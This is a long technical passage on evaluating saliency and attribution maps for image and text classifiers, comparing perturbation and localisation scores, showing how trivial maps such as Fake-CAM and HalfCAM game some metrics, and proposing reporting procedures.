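HiResCAM's disadvantage against Grad-CAM is much better evidence about the maps, because it depends less on how patches are removed. Grad-CAM had the better deletion score with all four removal methods, and the confidence intervals overlapped only when the removed patches were replaced with black.

Repeating the test with different fillings takes little extra work for most perturbation scores, because it reuses the same maps and network. Stassin and colleagues recommend several fillings for any comparison of methods, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026) reports insertion and deletion with two. The fillings should differ in kind. Black and white patches can both be far outside the normal range, so agreement between them is less convincing than agreement between, say, a blur and attention masking. Every version of the test should also include a random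 order, because selectivity gave stable rankings in Stassin and colleagues' study but ranked random maps well.

It is still unclear how much of a typical gap comes from the perturbation test. Measuring this would require scoring the same maps on localisation and on perturbation, with several ways of removing pixels. Klein and colleagues left localisation out of LATEC because localisation scores need annotated boxes, and Poolpol and colleagues didn't compute a localisation score.

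## Could one well-chosen score be enough?

When two scores disagree, the simplest remedy is to keep only the better one, but the choice of score can decide the result. In the brain tumour study, consistency training for Grad-CAM would appear to have improved the maps if judged only by RMA, and to have made them worse if judged only by deletion AUC.

The case for a single score is mostly practical. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) argue that using several separate scores makes attribution methods cumbersome to compare. But a score used alone can't be checked against others, so it must be hard to raise without improving the map. Poppi and colleagues also show that a popular score fails this requirement.

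### A map that wins by marking everything

The score is average drop, which multiplies the picture by the map, so that pixels with relevance 1 stay as they are and pixels with relevance 0 turn black. It then measures the percentage fall in the model's score for the target class. If the probability of "dog" goes from 0.80 to 0.60, the drop is 25%, and a rise counts as zero. A low average drop is supposed to mean that the map has found the pixels that support the prediction.

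Poppi and colleagues built a map called Fake-CAM, which gives every pixel a relevance of 1 except the one in the top left corner, which gets 0. Multiplying by this map hardly changes the picture, so the target score hardly falls. They compared it with real methods on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. These are the results for a ResNet-50:

| Map | Average drop (lower is better) | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
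|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.4% | 0.381 | 0.387 | about 0 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6% | 0.133 | 0.542 | 0.781 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 12.8% | 0.141 | 0.535 | 0.759 |
| Grad-CAM | 33.0% | 0.175 | 0.485 | 0.753 |

Fake-CAM had the lowest average drop on all six networks. It is easy to detect with deletion because nearly all its pixels are tied, so the order of removal is arbitrary. Insertion is less reliable for this, as Fake-CAM's insertion AUC on a VGG-16 was 0.357, well above Grad-CAM's 0.196.

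Poppi and colleagues designed the score in the last column, ADCC, to catch such maps. It combines average drop with two other quantities. Complexity is the average relevance per pixel once the map runs from 0 to 1, so a map that marks everything has a complexity of 1. Coherency is high if the attribution method produces the same map again when it gets the masked picture. ADCC is the harmonic mean

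ADCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop)].

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero whenever one of its parts is. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency and almost no drop, but its 1 − complexity term is nearly zero, so its ADCC is too.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, built an equally uninformative map, HalfCAM, that scores well on ADCC. It gives every pixel a relevance of 0.5, apart from one pixel at 0 and one at 1, which keep the rest at 0.5 when software rescales the map. Its complexity is 0.5, and its coherency is perfect because the map never changes. The network receives a dimmer copy of the whole picture. If its confidence doesn't drop, the ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1), or 0.75, about the same as Grad-CAM's in the table. Even if its confidence drops by 20%, the ADCC is 0.71. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs,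 Domeniconi and colleagues found that HalfCAM's ADCC was comparable to those of real methods.

Their replacement, ARCC, keeps coherency and complexity but replaces average drop with ROAD, measured here as the gap between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves. This gap is close to zero for a map without a meaningful order, which lowers the harmonic mean. A map of random values, HalfCAM and a near-copy of Fake-CAM all scored poorly on ARCC. Unlike ROAD alone, ARCC also depends on the sizes of the relevances. When Domeniconi and colleagues flattened a Grad-CAM++ map without changing its order, its ROAD score stayed at 0.71 while its ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

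This history is the best evidence for the view that better scores will solve the problem, since each version detects the trick that worked on the previous one. However, researchers have been slower to adopt the new versions. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) repeats the warning that Fake-CAM gets nearly perfect results on average drop and on how often confidence increases, but still uses confidence increase as one of its three main scores. Another of the three is ADCC. *JAFAR* (2025), which enlarges the coarse feature grids inside networks, also uses ADCC as a summary score.

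ARCC's resistance to three trivial maps also doesn't prove that it measures faithfulness. Domeniconi and colleagues tested this separately with coloured circles, squares and triangles pasted onto pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The same kinds of background appear behind every shape, so the background can't help a network name the shape. They correlated each score with the cosine similarity between the map and the shape, using ten attribution methods and four networks. ARCC had the highest correlation and average drop had the lowest. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC and plain ROAD did about equally well.

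However, cosine similarity with a mask is a localisation score, so this standard depends on the same assumptions as CLEVR-XAI. A network might tell triangles from squares by their corners alone. A map that evenly marks a fraction q of the shape, and nothing else, has a cosine similarity of √q, so a correct map of corners that cover a quarter of the shape would get only 0.5. Many of the shapes are also small, and ARCC's complexity term gives small maps a higher score whether or not they are right. This probably helps ARCC more here than it would on photographs of large objects.

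### Optimising for a score directly

Someone could also choose a score and search for the map that maximises it. If that map is a good explanation, this is evidence for the score. In 2021, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* used comprehensiveness and sufficiency as targets for such a search. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* reports a beam search that beat LIME on both scores, and also examines whether the search merely exploited them.

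The experiments used sentences from film reviews, 19 words long on average. With 100 partial orders kept at each step, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 (higher is better) and a sufficiency of 0.020 (lower is better), against 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME and 0.218 and 0.212 for a random order. It also did well on a score it had not optimised, the share of words one must remove to change the predicted label. That share was 25.2% for the search and 28.1% for LIME, the next best. Shuffling the search's rankings slightly did not make its scores collapse, which it might have done if the scores depended on a few unusual combinations of words.

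All these tests remove words from the same model's input, so they may share the same flaws. In a more independent test, the researchers planted the evidence themselves. They gave the reviews random labels, added or replaced words to match the new labels, and retrained the model, which then had to use the planted words to do well. When they added a single word, the search, occlusion and LIME always ranked it first. When they replaced common words, such as "a" with "the", 60% of the search's top-ranked words were planted, compared with 65% for SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) and 27% for a random order. When they added whole sentences for both labels, plain gradients found the planted words about as well as the search did, yet the gradients' comprehensiveness on the original reviews was only 0.327.

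So optimising for these scores doesn't produce nonsense, which counts in their favour, but it doesn't reliably produce the explanation closest to the truth. The paper notes that the planted-word test differs from the others because it uses information that the explanation method doesn't have access to. A method therefore can't maximise its score on that test just by querying the model.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised the same two scores without improving any explanation. The law in their title holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. They took a text classifier and an attribution method, and trained a second network to recognise whether a text was intact, consisted only of the marked words, or had the marked words missing. They then wrapped the two networks together:

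- For an intact text, the wrapper returns the original classifier's output.
- For the marked words alone, it returns a probability of 1 for the label.
- For a text without the marked words, it returns a probability of 0 for the label.

For example, suppose the classifier gives an intact review a 0.7 probability of being positive, and 0.4 when the marked words are removed. Comprehensiveness is then 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The wrapper reduces the 0.4 to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7 without changing the prediction for the intact review.

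The table shows what happened on a set of film reviews, where every explanation marks 10% of the words.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, original model | Comprehensiveness, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words with the wrapper scored far higher than LIME without it. Comprehensiveness rose by an average of 0.63 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Sufficiency improved by 0.20 there but by only 0.05 on the film reviews, where the original model was already 86% confident from the marked words alone.

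The wrapped model changes its output when the marked words are removed, so one could say it depends on them, but it does this only for mutilated texts that no user would submit. The result matters most for anyone comparing models or rewarding developers for high scores. It matters less for comparing attribution methods on one fixed model that nobody has tampered with, although even such a model may respond oddly to cut-up texts.

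An object detector's outline of the dog gets a perfect localisation score for any classifier, without any search or wrapper. Choosing maps by localisation alone can also exclude the accurate ones. In the nine-patch example, a map for Model 1 that puts some relevance on each of the four object patches and none elsewhere has an RMA of 1. The best removal order for such a map is o3, o1, o2, o4, with an AOPC of 0.28. The accurate map, which includes the snow, has an AOPC of 0.58.

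### Testing the scores for reliability

A different proposal is to test the scores themselves and keep the most reliable one. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) starts with a typical disagreement, in which plain gradient maps for handwritten digits pasted onto photographs ranked first of three methods on one faithfulness score and last on another. The researchers had no correct map to show which ranking was right, so they looked for faults in the scores that they could detect without one.

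The MetaQuantus framework tests a score's reliability by making small and large changes to the input or to the model's weights. A change is minor if the predicted label stays the same and disruptive if the label changes. A reliable score should barely react to minor changes and react clearly to disruptive ones. For each kind of change, MetaQuantus checks how the scores are distributed across pictures and how they rank the attribution methods. The methods should keep their order after a minor change, and every method should score worse after a disruptive one. This gives four results between 0 and 1, and their average is the score's reliability.

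Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, applied MetaQuantus to ten scores in five categories, using three datasets of satellite images with labels such as "forest" and "agricultural land". They also computed the ten scores for five attribution methods and a map of random values. The last column below, based on their published averages, gives the number of datasets on which the random map scored worse than all five methods.

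| Category | Score | Reliability | Random map last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness: does the map stay similar when the picture changes slightly? | Local Lipschitz Estimate | 0.79 | 0 of 3 |
| | Average Sensitivity | 0.68 | 0 of 3 |
| Randomisation: does the map change with the weights or the label? | Model parameter randomisation | 0.68 | 0 of 3 |
| | Random Logit | 0.60 | 0 of 3 |
| Complexity: does the map concentrate on few pixels? | Complexity | 0.63 | 3 of 3 |
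| | Sparseness | 0.57 | 3 of 3 |
| Faithfulness | IROF | 0.60 | 3 of 3 |
| | Faithfulness Estimate | 0.56 | 3 of 3 |
| Localisation | RRA | 0.52 | 3 of 3 |
| | Top-K Intersection | 0.51 | 2 of 3 |

Localisation scores did worst, for a reason specific to such images. If a forest fills the picture, the mask contains every pixel, so every map gets a perfect score. A score that always returns 1 passes the two tests with minor changes and fails the two with disruptive ones, so its reliability is 0.5. RRA and Top-K Intersection (the share of a fixed number of top pixels that lie in the mask) did barely better.

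Both faithfulness scores are perturbation scores, and they work poorly on the same pictures because every part of a field is evidence of a field. In one image, covering a patch of farmland with black raised the probability of "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. In another, the probability was still 0.98 after removing the most relevant 10% of pixels, and 0.64 after removing half. The Faithfulness Estimate correlates the relevance of removed pixels with the fall in the target score. When every fall is close to zero, that correlation is mostly noise, even for an accurate map.

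Complexity scores have a related problem because they favour concentrated maps, even when the relevant features fill the image. This also affects ADCC and ARCC, which include complexity terms. For a picture that was almost entirely forest, an occlusion map that covered the trees evenly had a sparseness of 0.08, while an LRP map that highlighted one small area had 0.47. Klotz and colleagues consider the LRP map the misleading one.

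The reliability of a perturbation score also depends on its settings. On one dataset, IROF's reliability was 0.58 when random values replaced the most relevant segments, 0.61 with black and 0.64 with the mean colour. It rose to 0.75 when Klotz and colleagues used the mean colour but removed the least relevant segments first. That would put IROF second in the table, so the ranking applies to particular versions of the scores.

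Klotz and colleagues recommend the four robustness and randomisation scores for their reliability, but none of the four ever ranked the random map last. The random map scored better than all five real methods on two datasets under Average Sensitivity, and on all three under Random Logit. RRA, the second least reliable score, ranked the random map last every time, though once by only 0.01.

This shows that reliability can't decide which score should stand alone. It isn't a defect in robustness scores, since they were not designed to test whether a map is right. A score can respond to changes exactly as it should and still measure something other than what we want to know. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that without correct maps nobody can establish whether a score measures the intended quality. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024), which borrows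 its reliability tests from psychology, describes reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient. Testing can therefore rule scores out, as with RRA, which is useless for a picture that is all forest.

### Is there one thing to measure?

If faithfulness is incompletely specified, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, then the search for the best faithfulness score is partly misguided. They write eight existing scores in a common form, in which each score results from three choices:

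- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs to compare with the original.
- **Assessment:** what response from the model counts in the map's favour.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine the results into one number.

AOPC is the average fall in the target score between the original picture and copies that lack its top-ranked regions, so a larger value is better. Insertion AUC uses copies that contain only the top-ranked regions, so a higher target score is better. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of features, all of the same size, and correlates the total relevance of each set with the resulting fall in the target score. All three are reasonable ways to check a map against a model, and the definition of faithfulness gives no reason to prefer one of them.

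The opposing view is that the scores are imperfect measurements of the same thing and will converge as the tests improve. There is good evidence that imperfect tests cause some of the disagreement. In the breast MRI study, black patches almost erased the difference between good maps and a random order, and attention masking restored it. *DocXEval* found strong agreement among several scores that used the same fillings. Despite their criticism, Hsia and colleagues don't consider the project doomed. They point out that differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy, emerged only after years of rival proposals.

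Shanklin and colleagues reply that their reconstructions reproduce each score's rankings exactly, so the scores differ because they define different quantities, not because of how well anyone calculates them. The map that marks only one of two fire engines shows this without any network. If either engine is enough for the full target score, the map's sufficiency is perfect, but its comprehensiveness is 0, as it would be for a map that marks a patch of road. Both results are exact, and no replacement value or retraining could make them agree.

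This proves that measurement error can't explain all disagreement, but not how much it explains in practice. The two explanations are compatible, and Shanklin and colleagues allow that some choices, such as the replacement value, could fall under either. Black patches may be a bad way to remove information from a scan, but in other settings changing the replacement value changes the question being tested.

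If the definition doesn't determine which score to use, the choice has to depend on the purpose of the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues illustrate this with credit decisions. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the missed payments and the recent applications. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

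Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this notice but fail elsewhere. If two factors are both present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one does nothing, so neither would be listed as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the notice's purpose counts against the Shapley ranking, but they don't claim that it supplies a replacement rule, so knowing the purpose narrows the choice of score but may not determine it.

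The same applies to pictures, because people ask different questions about them. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between "why husky?", "why husky and not Shih Tzu?" and "why dog?". Suppose a classifier gives "husky" a probability of 0.60 and "Shih Tzu" 0.30. Covering the legs lowers these to 0.40 and 0.10, while covering the eyes makes both 0.45. The legs matter more for "husky" on its own, because covering them lowers its probability by 0.20 rather than 0.15. But only covering the eyes closes the gap between the breeds, which stays at 0.30 when the legs are covered. A deletion test on the probability of "husky" would therefore favour a map of the legs even if the user had asked "why husky and not Shih Tzu?". To address this, *Rethinking Saliency Maps* proposes perturbation scores that track the gap between two labels, and others for groups of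 labels.

Shanklin and colleagues discuss only faithfulness, and they require every assessment of it to depend on the model's score for the original input or an altered one. A localisation score doesn't use the model's score, so it doesn't measure faithfulness in their sense. The gap between RMA and AOPC therefore differs from the gap between deletion and insertion, which both measure faithfulness. Better perturbation tests might remove errors from AOPC, but they would not make it agree with RMA when the model uses the background.

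Localisation scores also require choices, such as between boxes and outlines, one object and several, and mass and rank. The purpose could again decide these. If a hospital wants a map only to direct a radiologist to a lesion, one localisation score that measures overlap with the lesion might be enough. But in that case the hospital doesn't need an explanation of the classifier, and a network trained to outline lesions would probably work better than any attribution map.

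## Which scores should be reported together, and how should disagreement be read?

Most people who use attribution maps want to make a claim about the model, not just locate a lesion. They might claim, for example, that a network identifies tumours using the tumour itself. For that claim to hold, the network must depend on the regions that the map marks, which a perturbation score tests, and those regions must lie on the tumour, which a localisation score tests.

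### A procedure

1. Write down the claim that the map has to support.
2. Choose at least one score that tests the claim and at least one from the other family.
3. Fix all the settings before looking at any results.
4. Score a random map, a uniform map and a blob in the centre on the same pictures.
5. Repeat the perturbation test with a second way of removing pixels.
6. Check whether the maps change when random weights replace the model's learned ones.
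7. Report how much the results vary between pictures and, where it matters, between random seeds.

The evaluation settings include the target score, the type of mask, the method of pooling colour channels, the size and number of regions removed, and the choice of images. Someone who tries several options for each and reports only the best result can make a method look much better than it is, since pooling alone can greatly change relevance mass accuracy (RMA).

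Klein and colleagues fixed the settings of LATEC's 20 scores before ranking any attribution methods. They started from published values and adjusted them for any dataset on which a score hardly distinguished between the methods. This is reasonable, though it favours settings under which the methods differ. They chose the attribution methods' own settings by eye, using five pictures per dataset, which may favour maps that look right.

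The uniform map and the centre blob show how much of a localisation score could come from the mask's size and position alone. On one of Klotz and colleagues' satellite datasets, five attribution methods had an average RRA of 0.43 to 0.48. The random map had 0.42, so those scores were barely better than chance. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* suggests an edge detector as a harder baseline, since any valid explanation should beat a program that never uses the model.

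For perturbation scores, the random map should be about as coarse as the maps under test. If every pixel gets its own random value, the test removes scattered pixels, while with Grad-CAM it removes solid blobs, and a network may react differently to each. A fairer comparison for Grad-CAM is a 7 by 7 grid of random values, enlarged to the size of the image.

The second removal procedure guards against results like HiResCAM's on breast scans, where covering the removed regions with black patches hid its advantage over a random removal order. If researchers name a main procedure in advance and report both results whether or not they agree, they can't simply pick the better one.

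### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues' parameter-randomisation check compares two maps of the same picture for the same label. We make the first with the trained model and the second after replacing the model's weights with random numbers. The two maps should differ.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* measures the similarity of the two maps by the absolute value of Spearman's rank correlation between their relevances. A method fails if this value is above 0.2, the paper's own cut-off. Comparing the maps by eye is less reliable. If an overlay shows only magnitudes, a pixel whose relevance has gone from strongly positive to strongly negative looks the same as before.

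The paper ran the check on eight image datasets. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients passed on all of them, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on all of them. Score-CAM and XRAI, a method that adds up Integrated Gradients over image segments, failed on many, although their inventors had reported that they passed. Score-CAM's inventors had only compared maps by eye, and XRAI's had only used handwritten digits, on which XRAI passed again. The result depends on the dataset or the model, so a published pass on other data is not enough.

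A method can fail a randomisation test even if it uses the network's weights. Parts of a network that respond strongly to a picture may still contribute strongly after some of the layers are randomised, so the maps can rightly stay similar. The paper therefore randomises the whole network.

Passing the weight-randomisation check is weak evidence for an attribution method, because a map of random numbers also passes. Noisy gradient maps have an advantage for the same reason. Klotz and colleagues used a variant that measures how much more complex a map becomes when the model's weights are random. On one satellite dataset, the map of random numbers scored 0.36, better than occlusion (0.34) and LIME (0.23). The check is best used to discard failing methods before running slower tests.

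### Variation between pictures and seeds

The method with the higher average score can still be worse on most pictures. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.20 on ten pictures and loses by 0.01 on the other 90. A's average is higher by 0.011, but B is better on 90% of the pictures. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* therefore reports the share of pictures on which one method beats the other. It compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, the faster method that DeepSHAP builds on. When each was compared with a random map, their results were very similar, but on ImageNet DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the pictures for most scores. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most pictures for almost every score.

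Claiming that a way of training improves the maps requires training networks from several random seeds, because the claim covers every network trained that way. A claim about a single trained network requires no further training runs, but it may require repeated runs of the attribution method, because RISE and LIME use random samples and can give a different map each time.

### Combining the results

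A single average over all the scores can be misleading. If we average the ten scores that Klotz and colleagues report for their largest satellite dataset, LIME gets 0.46 and the random map gets 0.45. LIME did better on both faithfulness scores, at 0.61 against 0.39 and 0.54 against 0.44. But the random map got 0.96 on Random Logit, which rewards a method for giving different maps for different labels, and 0.60 on a robustness score where LIME got 0.05.

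Raw scores also have different scales. A correlation lies between −1 and 1, while infidelity is a squared error with no upper limit, so a few extreme values can dominate an average. Klein and colleagues avoid this by ranking the methods under each score separately:

1. Standardise the values of a score, and take the median over pictures for each combination of dataset and network.
2. Average these medians for each attribution method.
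3. Rank the methods under that score.
4. Repeat for every score, then report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks, separately for faithfulness, robustness and complexity.

The standard deviation of a method's ranks shows how closely the scores agree about it. On images, DeepSHAP ranked in the top six of 17 methods on nine of the 11 faithfulness scores, with a mean rank of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 3.1. LRP Attention, which combines a transformer's attention weights with relevance propagation, came first on three scores (pixel flipping, region perturbation and ROAD) and 16th or 17th on three others. Its mean rank of 7.5 would suggest a mediocre method, but its standard deviation of 6.0 shows that the choice of score matters far more for it than for DeepSHAP.

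Ranks have their own weaknesses. A lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.3, and several similar scores can count the same result more than once. A score that works badly also counts as much as any other. In LATEC, "sufficiency" measures whether pictures with similar maps get the same label, and Klein and colleagues admit that it hardly works on ImageNet, where a sample of 50 pictures rarely includes several with the same label. Without that score, LRP Attention's mean rank improves to 6.6 and DeepSHAP's worsens to 5.1, which nearly halves the difference between them.

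LATEC leaves localisation out, so anyone who adds localisation scores should rank them separately as well. A method that ranks second on localisation and 14th on perturbation should appear with both numbers, because their average of eighth hides the disagreement that needs explaining. Ranking the random map with the real methods also helps readers see which methods do worse than chance.

### What to put in the report

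Akter and colleagues recommend limiting each claim to the property the score measures, so a gain in RMA like CGC's supports only a claim about localisation. They advise reporting all the scores when they disagree, as insertion, deletion and IROF did in their study, because the disagreement shows how far the improvement extends.

They also advise measuring the property that a training method is designed to improve, which in CGC's case is the consistency of the maps.

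In July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps. Three items concern the mathematical definition of the attribution method. The other seven ask researchers to report:

- the model and the exact target score, such as a logit or a probability
- what counts as a feature (a pixel, patch or larger segment), and any smoothing, clipping or rescaling of the map
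- the baseline with which the attribution method compares the picture
- sample sizes, random seeds and uncertainty
- the result of at least one randomisation check
- at least one faithfulness score and at least one stability score
- the known problems of the method that may apply

The checklist is the paper's proposal and has no official status. It would prevent several of the misunderstandings described in earlier sections, but it doesn't include a localisation score, a random baseline or a second removal procedure. One of its worked examples reports an insertion AUC of 0.74 for Integrated Gradients without the starting canvas or the score of a random order, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good.

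### Reading the four outcomes

In the table below, a "high" localisation score means the attribution map does clearly better than both the uniform map and the centre blob. A "high" perturbation score means it does clearly better than a random order with both removal procedures.

| Localisation | Perturbation | Possible causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model uses the object and the map shows it; both scores reward something irrelevant, such as edges; the model uses a shortcut inside the mask | Compare with an edge detector, run the parameter-randomisation check, and alter suspected shortcuts on the object |
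| High | Low | The model uses background that the map misses; parts of the object can replace one another; the removal procedure hides too little or disrupts the model too much | Remove the whole object, with more than one filling |
| Low | High | The model uses a shortcut or suppressor outside the mask; the mask leaves out something relevant | Remove everything outside the mask, then train a new classifier on the outside alone |
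| Low | Low | The map is wrong or too noisy; the model barely responds to any removal; the mask and the removal procedure are both unsuitable | Try occlusion or another method to see whether any map beats a random order |

Two high scores do not prove that a map is right. In the nine-patch example, Map A scores well on both measures for Model 2, with an RMA of 0.92 and an AOPC of 0.52, compared with an AOPC of 0.12 for a random order. Yet it gives the wolf's back a relevance of 0.18, although the back has no effect on the target score. It also ranks both ears above the muzzle, although the muzzle contributes more than either ear.

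An intermediate result fits none of the four rows. If a method beats a random order when regions are blurred but not when they are covered with black patches, the removal procedure is the first thing to investigate, and it is too early to draw a conclusion about the map.

### Removing the object, then everything else

Testing whether the model uses the object doesn't require the attribution map. We remove the whole masked region and record how far the target score falls. Then we restore the region, remove everything else and record the fall again. The table shows the results for the two nine-patch models and two other simple models of a wolf in the snow.

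| Model | Fall without the object | Fall without everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, which uses the wolf and the snow | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model 2, which uses only the wolf | 1.0 | 0 |
| The wolf or the snow is enough | 0 | 0 |
| The model needs both | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the object and its surroundings make separate contributions that add up, and none of the contributions is negative, the two falls also tell us what RMA an accurate map would have:

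expected RMA = fall without the object / (fall without the object + fall without everything else).

For Model 1, the expected RMA is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. Map B has an RMA of 0.50 and Map A has 0.92, so Map A must overstate the object's contribution. We can conclude this without knowing the model's formula. For Model 2, the expected RMA is 1.0, and Map A is closer to it.

We can check whether the contributions add up by blanking the whole picture, which lowers the score by 1.0 in all four models. The falls from removing the wolf and the snow separately add up to 1.0 for Models 1 and 2, to 0 when either one is enough, and to 2.0 when both are required. A total well below the fall for a blank picture therefore suggests redundancy, and one well above it suggests that the model combines the object with its surroundings. If the target score rises when we remove the surroundings, they may contain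 a suppressor or evidence for another label.

When either the wolf or the snow alone is enough to keep the target score at 1.0, removing the wolf has no effect, and someone who ran only that test would conclude that the model doesn't use the wolf. Showing the model the wolf alone corrects this mistake, because the score stays at 1.0.

The test can also fail because of what replaces the missing region. A rectangular hole avoids leaving a wolf-shaped silhouette but also removes some of the background. Removing everything except a small tumour is an even larger change, since it might blank 97% of the scan. Putting the object on another picture's background is often a milder test. To check that a fall in the model's output is not just caused by damaging the image, we can remove a region of the same size and shape elsewhere.

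A fall in probability can also understate how much evidence the network has lost. Klein and colleagues point out that a two-label classifier's probability tends towards 0.5 as its input becomes unrecognisable. Hiding the tumour may therefore lower the probability by only 0.45, from 0.95 to 0.5, even if the network has lost all its evidence. The score for a blank picture, or for several unrelated ones, shows how far the probability can be expected to fall.

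Finally, the test needs a mask that separates the object from its surroundings, which is impossible for a satellite picture that is all farmland. In one example from Klotz and colleagues, the network still gave "agricultural land" a probability of 0.38 after they blacked out most of the picture. Even a correct mask isn't always enough. Removing a tumour also removes any compression trace on it, so the fall in the score doesn't show which of them the network was using.

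### Choosing scores for three purposes

Someone debugging a model mainly wants to know what that model uses, so the removal test should come first, followed by deletion on the map's top regions. A low RMA is a reason to look at what the map marks outside the object. The parameter-randomisation check is very important here because it can expose a method that merely redraws the object.

A developer can also test the attribution method on a planted shortcut. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends a version for text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues, who insert known cue words into the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on them, and check whether the attribution method ranks them near the top. For photographs, the cue could be a small coloured square. The planted shortcut should resemble the suspected one, because a method that finds a coloured square may still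 miss a faint scanner artefact that covers the whole picture.

Impact Coverage, one of the scores in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, requires no retraining. It adds a patch designed to change the network's prediction, then measures the overlap between the patch and an equal number of the map's highest-ranked pixels. Because the patch changed the prediction, at least part of it must have mattered. But the network may have reacted to only a few of the patch's pixels, and these patches have such strong contrast that an edge detector would probably find them too.

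When comparing attribution methods, the model and the pictures stay the same, and the claim is about average performance. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* recommends six steps: choose a baseline, choose the scores, discard methods that fail the parameter-randomisation check, run the rest, test them against the baseline, and compare the best ones in pairs. Its tests use the same pictures for every method and correct for the number of comparisons.

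The perturbation scores should include one that removes regions and one that removes pixels, since tests that remove regions favour occlusion. Klein and colleagues found this bias even when the removed regions differed in size from the ones occlusion uses. Localisation scores are most useful here when researchers control what the model can use, as in the grids of photographs.

**Checking a clinical tool.** A localisation score against a radiologist's outline shows whether the map would direct a doctor to the lesion. To support the claim that the tool bases its answer on the lesion, the developers also need a perturbation score with a realistic filling and the removal test on the lesion alone. They should report results separately for each diagnosis and, if possible, each hospital and scanner. In the brain tumour study, for example, deletion AUC differed greatly between gliomas and pituitary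 tumours, which the overall score did not show.

A clinical check should also include wrong predictions, which many test sets leave out, because doctors will see maps for those too. It should test whether these maps help doctors notice the mistakes.

None of the scores measure how a map affects the people who use it. A map could be faithful and well localised and still make doctors too confident in the tool. For medical uses, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends showing the results of several attribution methods and testing the explanations with experts in the field. It describes tests with real users on real tasks as rare, although they are often the most relevant to a decision.

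### Software and running time

Quantus, an open-source Python toolkit, computes many of the scores discussed here, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends it as a reference implementation. Klotz and colleagues used it for all ten of their scores. They made the maps with Captum, a library of attribution methods, and had to modify Captum, Quantus and MetaQuantus to handle images with several labels. Akter and colleagues used a smaller package, ExplainableAIImageMeasures, for insertion, deletion and IROF.

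Researchers who use a package still need to report their settings, because the defaults may not suit the data and two packages can use the same name for different scores. For example, "sufficiency" in LATEC is unrelated to the score of that name used for text.

Klein and colleagues have published LATEC's code, about 327,000 maps and 378,000 score values, so researchers can try a new score on existing maps. They warn against storing maps at lower numerical precision to save space, because even going from 64 to 32 bits rounded some maps to zero everywhere and produced invalid scores.

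Localisation scores add almost nothing to the computing time once the masks exist. In measurements by Klotz and colleagues, RRA took an average of 0.16 seconds, IROF took 13.3 seconds and the variant of the parameter-randomisation check took 11.1 seconds. Repeating IROF with a second filling would therefore add about 13 seconds each time. For large test sets, running both fillings on a random sample of the pictures would limit the computing time, and it is more informative than running one filling on every picture.
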